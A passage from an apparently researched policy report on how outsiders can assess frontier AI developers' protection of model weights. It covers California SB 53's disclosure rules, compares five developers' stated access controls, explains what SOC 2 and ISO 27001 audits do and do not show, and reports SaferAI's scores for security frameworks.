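Outsiders can't run these tests, so they must rely largely on what the company publishes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Its main duties fall on developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, archived in AGORA).

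Each developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers tampering and insiders as well as theft by outsiders, but it doesn't mention training data. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

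California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so a developer could probably comply without naming a sign-in method. The developer may also redact details to protect its cybersecurity, but it must then describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years.

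A developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives outsiders some reason to believe specific claims, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid making them. A developer that promises to require a hardware key for every access to weights breaks its promise if it allows even one exemption, whereas "appropriate access controls" could describe almost anything. Lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

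The California Assembly's *SB 53* describes an earlier draft of the bill that would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers dropped the requirement.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The theft or alteration of weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone had used the weights to cause harm might therefore not have to report it under this law.

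### What five developers say

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies. The comparison below relies largely on that paper for Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta has since replaced the framework they rated with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Developer | Control the company states | Outside checks it reports | What it leaves unstated |
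|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Physical security key, written reason and second person's approval for access to weights | SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 for its security programme; an audit of the early design of its weight protections | How many exceptions remain; what the auditors found |
| OpenAI | MFA, multi-party approval and logging for unreleased weights | SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 for its security programme | Which factors the MFA requires |
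| Google DeepMind | RAND security levels matched to a model's capabilities | No substantial process in the framework that SaferAI rated | How outsiders could confirm that it meets those levels |
| Meta | Earlier framework: only a small number of experts may access the riskiest models. Current framework: an overview of weight security in each model's preparedness report | No substantial process in the earlier framework | Earlier framework: most details of its security measures |
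| xAI | Encryption of weights, role-based access and monitoring | SOC 2 Type II for its security programme | Any sign-in method |

Anthropic makes the most specific claims about sign-in, although it published most of them in May 2025 and may have changed its controls since. It also admitted that it still had exceptions and bypasses to reduce, and that it wanted better figures on whether staff resolved them on time. This admission makes the rest of the account more believable, but Anthropic didn't say how many exceptions it had, so readers can't judge the size of the problem.

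Like the EU code, OpenAI's framework would allow a password combined with a text-message code. The company probably uses stronger authentication in practice, since the FIDO Alliance reports that OpenAI protects its staff with YubiKeys. OpenAI mentions "hardware-backed security" in a 2025 statement about its partnerships with other countries, but this could refer to security keys, chips in its servers or both.

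In December 2025, xAI stated that its framework complied with SB 53 (xAI, 2025). The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) is slightly more specific because it bases the company's security on the NIST standard 800-171, which requires MFA but doesn't require it to resist phishing. The wording "based on" also lets xAI skip some of the standard's requirements.

A company that doesn't mention a control may still have it. Google gave its staff security keys years ago, and a framework about dangerous model capabilities may not be where it describes them. Conversely, a company may claim a control that nobody outside can check. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, combined several developers' public documents and relevant laws into a description of a typical AI company. The documents described access controls in some detail but didn't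 say who was responsible for the access policy. Each company may well have someone in that job, but an outsider can't tell who would notice if a long series of small, reasonable changes had given too many people access.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 show

For a SOC 2 report, a company describes a system and its controls, and an independent accounting firm assesses them against general security criteria. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the failures the accountants found.

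ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks. To be certified, a company has to assess its risks, choose controls and justify leaving out any that the standard lists. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

Both are evidence that outsiders have looked at the company and that it has basic routines, such as removing accounts when people leave. Neither requires hardware keys or limits how many people can copy weights. The company also decides which systems to include, so a report on its customer chatbot may leave out the research cluster that stores the checkpoints.

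Auditors often check samples. Suppose four of Larkmoor's 400 staff accounts have app-code exemptions, and an auditor examines 25 randomly chosen accounts. She has a 77% chance of missing all four. If she exported the settings of all 400 accounts, she would find every exemption in a few minutes.

A SOC 2 Type II report can still provide good evidence about the security of weights if the company includes the right control. Larkmoor could include a rule that nobody copies full weights without a dedicated hardware key and two approvals, and have the auditor check every copy made that year. Companies usually share these reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential, so the public learns that a report exists but not what the auditor tested.

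### How the frameworks scored

Weight security is one of the elements that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds across the same 12 companies' policies, but they describe it in very different amounts of detail. For their security measures, Stelling and colleagues gave these scores:

| Company | Score for security measures |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% |
| Microsoft | 49% |
| Anthropic | 40% |
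| OpenAI | 40% |
| Meta | 10% |
| xAI | 0% |

Amazon scored well because it gave nearly three pages of specifics, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI received no credit because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". xAI's 2026 framework repeats almost the same phrase but adds the measures in the comparison above, so it would probably score higher now.

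The scores measure what companies promise in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ, that they checked whether commitments were present but not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. A company with excellent security and a short framework would score badly. Microsoft came second, but readers could not have learned from its framework about the test account that Midnight Blizzard used.

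The scores for outside verification are more worrying, because such verification could settle such doubts. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for having outsiders confirm that their security was sufficient, and each scored 25%. Anthropic had planned independent audits but had not made them mandatory. OpenAI required them for models with "High" capability but gave no details for its more dangerous "Critical" category.

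Developers can't safely publish everything, but they could give most of the useful evidence to a regulator, a major customer or an independent auditor in confidence:

- how many people and programs can read the weights, counting everyone who could give themselves access
- how many exceptions are open, and the age of the oldest
- which systems the SOC 2 report covers, and which controls for weights the auditor tested
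- where the last penetration testers started, what they were forbidden to try, and whether they reached the weights
- how many test calls the help desk received, and how many resets it granted.

A developer that runs the tests in this section already has these figures, so one that can't produce them within a few days probably hasn't traced the access paths to its weights.
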